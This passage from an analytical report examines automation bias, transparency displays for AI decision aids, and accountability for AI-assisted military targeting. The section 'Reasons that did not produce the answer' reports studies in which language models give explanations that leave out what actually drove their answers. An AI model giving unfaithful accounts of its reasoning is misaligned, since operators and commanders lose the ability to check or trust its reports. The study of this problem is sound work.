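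"Overtrust" describes these cases better than "distrust" describes Vincennes, but it can wrongly attribute the error to the operators. The crew that shot down the Tornado had poor evidence, and what they had (the missing transponder reply) seemed to support the label. They did not ignore contrary evidence, which is what usually happens in automation bias. Planners knew more than the crew, including how many friendly aircraft would be flying, and could have estimated how few anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire.

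A Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon on Patriot's performance noted that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have produced about four false labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would have been false. The task force also pointed out that several batteries could observe each flight, which gave the system many more chances to make a mistake.

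The task force also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This design suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, in which a crew could not examine each track, but it was much less suited to a sky with many friendly aircraft and very few missiles. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

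In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have helped. The board of inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, which would have given the Patriot crew new information. Rogers, by contrast, waited and heard the same false report again. The Patriot crew would also have risked their lives by waiting if the original classification had been right.

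### From volunteers to trained crews

Most volunteers in these experiments had much less to lose than a Patriot crew. The top performer in each condition of the alien task earned a three-dollar bonus. The volunteers were also a selected group, since 44 of the 207 people who started the first experiment failed the practice questions and did not continue. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that doctors and other professionals depend on prior knowledge, whereas the puzzles could be solved from what was on the screen. Daly's officers were more like real operators, but they were not trained weapons directors, and he warns that a quiet laboratory may not have felt like a command post.

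Professional skill changes some results. Controllers who anticipate conflicts seem less vulnerable to false alerts, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. But the pilots with icing aids and the controllers with imperfect automation still performed worse when their tools erred. Expertise protects people mainly when they have enough time and independent evidence to use it.

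Training can also make the problem worse. Students in an experiment usually learn that an aid is imperfect, and many see it fail several times within an hour. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system and to shoot early, and a crew may work for months without seeing a serious classification error. The capsule studies suggest that people are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they have never seen the aid fail. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how readily a trained crew would accept a rare error.

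Real stakes could increase or decrease reliance. An operator might check more carefully for fear of killing a friendly pilot, or fire sooner for fear of a missile. The two disasters do not show which effect is stronger, because investigators studied them only after people had died. Crews who made the same misjudgements but corrected them in time, or who trusted a correct label and shot down a real missile, received much less scrutiny.

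Laboratory participants also mostly worked alone. On Vincennes, crew members took one another's misreadings as evidence, and the captain had no easy way to know how many independent observations supported what he heard. A team can catch errors that an individual would miss, but only if its members look at the data separately. Experiments on single operators can't measure that benefit or show how quickly a confident report spreads through a team.

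The general mechanisms found in experiments with students are easier to apply to military crews than the numbers are. A crew with no time to check a tool's advice has to follow it or do without it, just as a student would. But a 2.5-fold increase in workload would not necessarily raise the crew's acceptance of doubtful advice by 20 points. A unit could measure the effect of workload by inserting known errors into exercises, first with 12 aircraft on the screen and then with 30, and recording what each operator checked and how long the order took. If operators caught most of the errors with 12 aircraft and accepted them with 30, the commander would know roughly how many aircraft one operator could handle before needing a second.

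## What explanations do to operators' judgement and speed

A unit may not have enough people to add a second operator. Designers more often try to help the first operator by showing why the tool produced an output. They hope she can then judge the output faster and trust it to the right degree. But "explanation" covers several kinds of information, and some of them only make the output more convincing.

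### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose a tool labels an object in a drone image as a missile launcher. It could show the evidence behind the label, such as the image and the time the drone took it. It could highlight the features that most affected the label, such as a long tube on the back of a vehicle. It could give a rationale, a written statement of why the object is a launcher. It could also list alternatives it rejected, such as a mobile crane, or its known limits, such as poor accuracy at dusk.

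| Kind of explanation | Can expose a wrong label if | Cannot expose it if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the image plainly shows a crane | the image is out of date or too blurred for a person to judge |
| Features | the highlight falls on a shadow | the highlight falls on a good decoy |
| Rationale | it includes a claim the operator can check and find false | it would fit any launcher equally well |
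| Rejected alternatives | one of them fits her other information better | the right answer is not on the list |
| Known limits | present conditions match those in which the tool fails | the tool fails for a reason nobody has recorded |

An explanation helps an operator tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it tends to be less convincing when the output is wrong. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100, and its explanations convince the operator for 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. About 91% of the outputs that convince her will be right, barely more than the 90% of all outputs that are right, so the explanations have told her almost nothing. If they convince her for only 20% of the wrong outputs, that 91% rises to about 98%. The outputs that fail to convince her are then right only about half the time, so she knows which ones to check more carefully.

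*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether or not it is right, unless the explanations let them verify its answer quickly. This added trust can still improve results when the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person, but it does harm when the AI makes more.

### What the tool is doing, why, and what it expects

Military researchers usually call this subject "transparency". Many use a model that Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014, which divides what a display can show into three levels. Level 1 gives the tool's goal and proposed action, such as sending drone 2 to a search area. Level 2 adds the reasoning, for example that drone 2 is harder to detect. Level 3 adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty, for example that the drone should arrive in 14 minutes but fog could delay it. The levels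 measure how much a display shows, not whether an operator could use it to catch a mistake.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct several uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. The software was wrong in three of eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust both rose as the software became more transparent, and people took no longer to respond.

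Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run larger experiments on a similar task. Participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect them. The factors are weighted differently in each mission, and hazards on the route change the scores. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people used a tool that was 65% or 90% reliable. One display showed the tool's final scores as bars. A fuller display also showed which hazards the tool had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

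People with the fuller display made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. They also responded correctly to more of the right recommendations (94% against 88%), and this gain was larger with the less reliable tool. However, a response counted as correct only if the person both accepted the recommendation and said whether the tool's figures were accurate. Part of the gain may therefore come from people spotting more errors in the figures rather than accepting good advice more often.

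The fuller display did not help people reject wrong recommendations. When the tool was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of them with the fuller display and 67% with the plainer one. Trust depended on the tool's reliability and not on the display.

That experiment had no group without an explanation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) included one, and its 142 student participants completed missions with and without recommendations. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no added information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores alone, and 15.7 seconds when the display also showed how the tool had calculated them. Participants decided faster with the fuller explanation than with the partial one, but neither sped up decisions compared with no explanation.

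The extra time came with some gain in accuracy. When the tool made recommendations, students with added information chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the tool alone and 86% for the students by themselves in training. Judging from the published averages, the information prevented about five errors per 100 decisions and added about three seconds to each decision, or roughly a minute for every error avoided. That delay is worthwhile for most staff work, but perhaps not for an air defence crew with several tracks waiting. When the tool made no recommendation, the same information slowed students down without significantly improving their accuracy.

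Results from other laboratories are less consistent about speed. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covered 17 experiments published by January 2021, about half of them military. When people had to accept or reject a tool's proposals, transparency generally improved their decisions without adding to their workload. Of the studies that timed these responses, two found that transparency made people faster, one found that it made them slower, and one found no difference. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise.

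A badly placed explanation can also do harm. In one of the few experiments with professionals, licensed nuclear plant operators who had separate screens showing what the plant's automation was doing noticed fewer deviations in the plant itself. The reviewers suggest that the operators could not watch the automation and the plant at the same time.

### When an explanation saves time

An explanation takes time to read, so it speeds up a decision only if it shortens the check by more than that:

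reading time + check with the explanation < check without it

In the 2025 experiment, students who saw only a final score had to recalculate it from the map to check it. Students with the fuller display could compare the hazard symbols on the bars with those on the route and notice if one was missing. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to these simple graphics, and point out that several earlier studies had used text or more complicated pictures.

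An explanation only slows down an operator who would have accepted the output unchecked. One answer is to show the full explanation only on request. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this in two experiments with 161 students in total. The students asked for the full explanation in about 41% of missions, and more often in missions they considered difficult. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter never asked. Students' decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they always saw the fuller or the plainer display. In the second experiment, the fuller display helped only after practice, not in the first block, so a unit that installs explanations without training people to use them may see little effect.

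Some plans, like the alien prescriptions, are much quicker to check than to produce. A planner can confirm within minutes that a proposed route leaves a bomber enough fuel. It is harder to confirm that the route is the best available, because she would have to compare it with the others. A list of rejected routes could help, particularly if each came with a reason she could check, such as a closed airfield. But the tool can list only the routes it generated, and a list of obviously poor ones would make its choice look better than it is.

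### A marked image and a paragraph of reasons

Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to search a satellite image for a launcher without help. If the tool draws a box around the object, she can check it and decide in perhaps five seconds. If the tool instead writes a 100-word paragraph that only compares the site to known launch sites, she spends about 25 seconds reading it and still has to search the image, which brings her total to 115 seconds.

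Words can work as well as a box on the image if they direct the operator to the same evidence. "Beside the tree line, 40 metres north of the bridge" takes two seconds to read and gives the location. A box may draw her attention away from a second launcher elsewhere in the image, and there is no box when the tool misses a target. A box also doesn't show which feature inside it the model responded to, such as the vehicle or the tracks leading up to it.

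One experiment suggests that written reasons achieve little when they are general statements. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) gave 61 students 15 seconds to decide whether a picture of terrain contained a tank, while they also used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target. An automated aid suggested an answer, which was right 60% of the time for half the students and 90% for the rest. Each student saw the answer with no reasons in some blocks of trials, and with two or four lines of reasons in others.

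Students trusted the more reliable aid more (9.5 against 6.9 on a 12-point scale), but the number of lines had no significant effect on their trust. Neither reliability nor reasons changed how often they handed the task over to the aid, and many never did so. Lehman suggests they were too busy with the joystick to use the reasons. About a quarter could not say afterwards which of several lines had never appeared.

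The content of the lines may also explain why they did not raise trust. In a typical pair, the aid reported that it had analysed traffic patterns and that these resembled hostile movements. Nobody can check a claim about traffic against a still picture of terrain, and the aid gave the same sort of reasons when it was wrong, so a rise in trust would have been worrying.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. When Lehman looked only at ratings from later in the session, trust was lower with more lines of reasons. But the ratings for each number of lines came from different points in the session, and trust was changing over time anyway, so the lines may not have been the cause. The choice of questionnaire also matters. In an earlier study of a simulated coffee factory that Lehman describes, transparency affected trust on one standard scale but not on another.

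### Showing the conditions in which a tool fails

Information about a tool's limits helps operators more in telling right outputs from wrong ones, as long as they can see whether the limits apply. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 people had to reassign surveillance aircraft and sensors to new tasks at short notice. They worked by hand, with a tool whose recommendations were right 80% of the time, or with a version that also displayed the current state of the factors that made the recommendations more or less reliable.

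When the tool was right, people achieved better surveillance coverage than they did by hand. When it was wrong, their performance suffered, but the displayed context made up for some of the loss. The study had only 17 participants, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. Its conclusions are also about how much the tool's errors hurt performance, not about response time, so they do not show that context makes replanning faster.

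Charles River Analytics, which develops explanations for military AI, reports a similar benefit. In an interview for JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), the company's Jeff Druce said his team had tested AI agents that did well in some situations and badly in others. He said users who saw explanations better understood what drove the agents' decisions and were better at judging when to deploy them. The interview gives no figures, and the company has an interest in the result.

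Whether raw evidence can reveal a failure depends on the cause of the failure. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked people to decide whether to close a school because of snow. They used an automated forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without the data behind it. In the first experiment, with 208 people, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict, and the data agreed with the error. In the second, with 163 people, the errors came from software miscalculations, so the data contradicted the forecast and an attentive user could catch the mistake.

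Participants reported high trust with or without the data, and the results showed only signs of a trend for the data to help more when the forecast was less reliable. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of error applies to military tools. An operator who can see a tool's sources may catch a misreading of them, but not an error in the sources themselves, such as the outdated maps of Minab.

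### Accepting wrong advice

The most serious objection to explanations is that they can make people accept more of a tool's mistakes. This concern goes back at least to the 2003 studies with camouflaged soldiers, in which people relied too much on an aid when they knew why it might err. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong recommendations and at telling right ones from wrong, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024).

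Later work is more favourable overall but does not remove the concern. In the 2024 paper, 131 students used a 75% reliable tool more accurately and decided faster when it had a fuller display. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* pooled six experiments from the same research group. On average, fuller displays made people faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust. People accepted more correct recommendations but did not reject significantly more wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the tool in general.

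How much this inclination matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first of that paper's two student experiments, people accepted 92% of right recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the plainer one. The published scores imply that they also accepted roughly 33% of wrong recommendations instead of 28%, although that difference could be due to chance. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, the fuller display would then lead people to accept about three more right recommendations per 100 and one more wrong one, so they would make fewer mistakes in total. But the fuller display would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be when the recommendation is to fire.

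Explanations may save time partly because people check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify a tool's advice with a calculator, at a small financial penalty. With the more transparent display, they used the calculator less and no longer slowed down for high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate. The display may have let them check by eye what they would otherwise have calculated, or it may simply have reassured them, and decision times alone would not distinguish the two.

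Telling people to be careful does not seem to improve their judgement. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the software prompted participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate. The prompts did not make them more accurate, with or without a fuller display.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically, differ on the overall benefit of transparency. Short summarises one from 2023 by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly reduced errors. When the automation failed, transparency reduced errors much less than in routine use (0.44 against 1.02 on a standardised scale) and increased people's dependence on the automation much more (0.92 against 0.22). By contrast, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance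 on average. The displays in these studies ranged from graphs to lines of text, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular tool.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The vehicle-selection displays showed calculations that determined the tool's recommendation. A language model's written reasons may not be what determined its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output, and an explanation can be clear, relevant and even true without being faithful.

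In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct choice was always option A. Models then tended to choose A for new questions as well, and produced plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern.

Newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer, but this working can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the working mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now far from the best available, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

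A model's written reasoning can still be informative. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR found that models were much more likely to mention a hint when it was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. This suggests that written reasoning is a better record of long calculations than of simple influences, such as a preference the user has mentioned in passing. Researchers also disagree about how to score faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) concerns how far the results depend on the classifier that decides whether reasoning is faithful, so a single percentage for a model means little without the method used to calculate it.

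*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's working and its final answer. The researchers could see the working, but an operator whose screen shows only the answer and a short justification could miss an influence that appears in it.

A staff officer might tell a language model that the colonel favours the northern route, then ask it to compare two routes. The model recommends the northern route and gives its stronger bridges as the reason. To test whether the bridges mattered, she can delete the remark about the colonel and ask again, then restore the remark and swap the bridge ratings. If the recommendation changes when she deletes the remark but not when she swaps the ratings, the stated reason did not produce it. She would have to repeat each version several times because the model's answers can vary between runs. This is too slow for an urgent decision,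 but a unit could do it when testing the tool.

An unfaithful reason may still be a good one. If engineers confirm that the northern bridges can carry tanks and the southern ones cannot, the officer has grounds to choose the northern route, whatever led the model to recommend it. But she cannot use the reason to predict the model's next recommendation. If the colonel favours the southern route next time, the model may recommend that one and justify it just as fluently by citing shorter distances, without mentioning the bridges.

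## Explaining a decision to the commander, and who answers for it

The staff officer whose language model chose the northern route because of its bridges still has to tell her colonel why he should take it. Supporters of explainable tools expect her to pass on the tool's reasons so that he can decide and later defend the decision to others. But she may pass on reasons she has not checked, he may never learn that they came from software, and an investigator may find no record of the reasons or their source.

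### Accountability, causes and liability

Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), who described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. A commander's forum may be a superior, a board of inquiry, a court martial or a parliament.

Causal responsibility is much broader, because it covers everything that contributed to an outcome. A faulty transponder probably helped cause the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, but a transponder cannot give reasons for what happened. Software can also cause a wrong decision, but only people can answer for it. They include those who built, tested and deployed the software, as well as those who used it.

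Legal liability is a duty under a particular law to pay damages or accept punishment. American law bars damages claims against the government over the military's combat activities in wartime. A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, often protects suppliers too if their equipment met government-approved specifications and they disclosed the dangers they knew about. A bereaved family may therefore have nobody to sue, even though the commander still has to justify the strike to his superiors. Conversely, a supplier that settles a lawsuit may pay damages without explaining anything.

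### Explanations before and after the decision

The operator explains her recommendation to the commander before he decides, and the explanation has to help him decide. He needs to know what she recommends, how sure she is and what could make her wrong, sometimes within seconds. Afterwards, the commander may have months to prepare his own explanation for superiors, investigators or a court. He has to establish what he knew at the time and why his choice was reasonable.

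A briefing can inform the commander well and still leave no record for investigators. Suppose an operator tells the commander that an image is two days old, and the commander orders a second look. If nobody records the conversation, neither of them can prove that it took place. A complete log may give investigators everything they need, but a commander with only one minute cannot read it.

Memory is a less reliable account of a decision than a record made at the time. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots responded to a false engine-fire warning, and many later recalled supporting signs that had not been there. On USS Vincennes, the data tapes, rather than the crew's recollections, showed that the airliner was climbing.

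When someone asks a language model afterwards why it made a recommendation, the model writes a new explanation that may not describe what produced the recommendation. The supplier may also have updated the model in the meantime. Traceability means having a record from which others can reconstruct what data, model and human steps led to an output, and most of that record has to be made at the time.

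### Why the grounds for an output should be available

The case for making a tool's grounds available to the commander runs as follows:

1. The commander answers for the decision.
2. Answering for it means giving reasons.
3. Some of those reasons rest on the tool's output.
4. The grounds for that output must therefore be available.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Filler (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*. He adds that a commander may also be at fault for refusing AI that could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians, so choosing a slower human process does not free anyone from responsibility.

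What a commander decides is less clear when a tool produces targets quickly. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. No single commander could have weighed each one. Commanders who approve lists and delegate the rest answer mainly for the procedure, including how many targets they gave each analyst and how much checking they required.

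Answering for a decision usually involves giving reasons, even when someone seems to be punished for the outcome alone. Navies often dismiss a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep, but he would usually have to explain how he had trained and instructed the officer on watch. His superiors would need those reasons to tell bad luck from carelessness. They would also need a commander's reasons for using an AI tool. Even a very good tool will sometimes be wrong, so a bad outcome alone does not prove that the commander was wrong to use it.

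Whether a reason for a decision rests on the tool's output depends on what other evidence the commander had. If the operator can plainly see a missile launcher in the image, the commander can cite the image and leave out the tool's label. The record should still mention the tool, because it determined where the operator looked.

A strike in Syria in 2019 illustrates the difference. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

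Detecting a vehicle does not establish that it is hostile, so even a perfect explanation of the detection would not have justified the attack, and the commander needed other reasons. Maven's part in the strike became public only years later, so journalists who investigated before then could not ask whether the alert had made an ordinary vehicle look suspicious.

The argument's conclusion is ambiguous, because "grounds" can mean how the model produced the output, the evidence that this output is true, or the evidence that the tool is usually right in such conditions. A commander who has to defend a decision needs good reason to think the output was true, and he can have that without knowing what led the model to its recommendation, as with the northern bridges. The argument therefore supports keeping evidence and records, but it does not establish that software must explain its own workings.

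### A tested record in place of an explanation

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a similar view in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argued that a person can be justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability comes from testing, checks on how stable the results are, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. By this standard, a commander could answer, "This tool has been right 95% of the time in tests", without knowing how it works.

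That is often a good answer for identifications, since people can find out later whether a label was right. But an overall figure can be misleading about a particular case. Ana's tool, in the earlier example, was right 80% of the time overall but only 65% at night, so a commander who cited the overall figure for a night-time track would overstate how likely that label was to be right.

To use the record properly, he has to know which conditions affect the tool and whether they apply now. Durán and Formanek could accept this, since their evidence includes how results change with conditions. Their argument therefore weakens the demand to explain a model's inner workings more than the demand for information about the case at hand. It also helps little with forecasts of an enemy's intentions, because there may be no record long enough to cite.

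### Human advisers who cannot explain themselves

Commanders have always relied on people who cannot fully explain their judgements. An experienced sonar operator may recognise a submarine without being able to say what gave it away. People also sincerely give false reasons for their choices. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand full transparency from algorithms are applying a double standard.

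The comparison is fair as far as inner workings go, but a commander has more ways to judge a human adviser's advice. He may have worked with her for months and know when she tends to be overconfident. She can tell him that she did not look at the second image, and she risks her career if she lies about it. A language model can also answer questions about its advice, but it may invent the answer and has no career to lose. These differences are good reasons to check software's claims more often than a trusted colleague's, but not to expect a better account of how it thinks.

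### Blame without control

Asking the operator for reasons can also make her the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand, but public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

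Suppose an operator receives 60 recommendations an hour and needs three minutes to check each one properly, so she can check at most 20. If her unit requires her to approve or reject all 60, the log will contain at least 40 decisions an hour on recommendations she had no time to check properly. An investigator who sees only her approvals will blame her, but one who also sees when the recommendations arrived will want to question whoever set the pace.

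On-screen explanations could make the operator's position worse. If the tool displayed a warning with each recommendation, its supplier could say she had been warned, even if she had only four seconds to read it. A fair record would therefore include her decision, how many items she was handling, how long she had for each and what was on her screen.

### What the rules require

The main American, British and NATO policies call for both traceability and understanding, but none clearly requires an operator to explain how a model reached a particular output. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for all its AI, while its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977)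 contains the main treaty rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

| Text | Records that others can check | Understanding or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology |
| Directive 3000.09 | Auditable technologies and data sources | Relevant personnel can explain these, and trained operators can readily understand the controls and displays |
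| British policy | Audit of either the system or its outputs | Relevant people have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs |
| NATO strategy | Methods, sources and procedures open to review | AI applications are appropriately understandable |
| Additional Protocol I | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |

The words "appropriate" and "relevant" sensibly allow an operator to know less about a model than the engineer who tests it, but they leave each organisation to decide how much less. The British policy is unusual in stating openly that people may be unable to explain some machine-learning systems fully. It calls for an audit that satisfies those who are accountable. This approach is close to Durán and Formanek's position.

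NATO combines explainability and traceability in a single principle, although an organisation can have either without the other. Investigators who have the original data and model version may be able to rerun a case that nobody can explain, but they may be unable to verify an explanation if there is no record of the case. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for both in all military systems, and for those systems to work at a speed and scale their users can cope with.

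Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, objects that the phrase is undefined, and wants people to have the time and information they need to judge. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although the Pentagon's statement to NOTUS described it as keeping a human operator "in the loop".

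The American rules were under revision in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claimed in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The directive seems to have survived the memo, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* gives a 90-day deadline, which ran out in early September, and says the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

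The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the June memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability while speeding up adoption. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the signing to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. An analyst quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise such directives without asking Congress. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would legally require humans to make the final decision to use lethal force. Even then, the person making that decision might not know where the information had come from.

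The law of war does not require a commander to explain software either. "Command responsibility" makes commanders criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so a wrong label does not by itself make a commander liable in this way. A commander's own decision to attack falls under a different rule in the Protocol, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

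Courts judge such decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of a charge over the devastation of northern Norway. He had ordered it because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges considered how the situation had appeared to him. Under that standard, a good record can protect a commander who acted carefully on false information. The record can also count against him, for example by showing that he ignored a map's age when the tool displayed it.

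### One recommendation, two briefings

Suppose a tool has found what it identifies as a missile launcher in a quarry. The operator could simply tell the commander:

> The system recommends striking a missile launcher at the quarry, with 91% confidence.

Or she could give him the grounds:

> I recommend a drone pass before we strike the quarry. The system found a missile launcher there in one drone image, taken at dusk 40 minutes ago. It often mistakes cranes for launchers at dusk. This morning's satellite picture shows no crane. I have not confirmed that the vehicle is still there, and I have no recent information about the house beside it.

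The bare recommendation gives the commander almost nothing to question. From the fuller briefing, he learns that the identification depends on one image, that the tool performs poorly in these conditions, and that nobody has checked the house. He may also notice that a crane could have arrived since the morning. The operator can give this briefing without knowing how the model works. American intelligence analysts already work under a similar rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires them to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions.

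At 150 words a minute, the bare recommendation takes about 6 seconds to say and the fuller briefing about 28. If the screen lists the source, its age and the tool's known limits, the operator might need another 10 seconds to read them, so the fuller version adds about half a minute. Finding the satellite picture takes longer, but that is part of checking the output, whether or not she briefs anyone. If the tool does not display its sources, she may need several minutes to find them, and most of that delay comes from the tool's design.

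Half a minute hardly matters in a 72-hour planning cycle, but it would have taken about 15% of the time available to the captain of Vincennes and more than half of the Patriot crew's minute. Over 1,000 targets, a commander would spend nearly eight hours listening to the fuller briefings, compared with less than two for the bare recommendations.

When time is short, the operator can give only the most important facts: "Possible launcher, one image, 40 minutes old, not confirmed." That takes about four seconds. The bare recommendation takes longer and is much less useful, because it includes "the system recommends" and "91% confidence" instead of the age of the image. A unit could agree on the shorter format in advance and keep the remaining reasons in the log.

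The drone pass may take ten minutes, much longer than the briefing, but the commander can now decide whether it is worth waiting for. If he had heard only the recommendation, he would not know he had that choice.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported this for CNN in September, citing four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air.

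*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used further help from AI to write this up in the usual format of an intelligence report. According to CNN passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation. They found the mistake and the AI's part in it, and the military called off the operation.

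No official has publicly confirmed this account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war", but the claim about war is that person's judgement.

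If the account is right, the officers planning the boarding could have cited an intelligence report about nuclear components to anyone who asked for their reason. They did not know that the report relied on a chatbot's reading of the evidence. Its standard format made this harder to suspect, because readers of such a report expect an analyst to have weighed the sources.

The single line "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has compared its answer with the manifest" could have helped. It takes a few seconds to read and would have shown the planners what to check. An explanation written by the chatbot might have had the opposite effect, because a fluent account of why the cargo looked nuclear would have made the report more convincing.

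A human analyst could also have misread the manifest. The chatbot may have added speed and a professional finish, which let the mistake get further before anyone questioned it. The closer look took time, but it stopped a boarding based on that mistake. CNN also reported that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying AI-generated information.

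### The Minab strike and the September hearing

Months after the strike on the girls' school in Minab, the basic questions about AI remained unanswered. In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked the defence secretary whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Admiral Cooper later told a Senate committee that the investigation was still under way, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, published by Senator Kelly's office.

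| Claim about Minab | Standing |
|---|---|
| The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children | Well established, although counts range from 168 to more than 175 |
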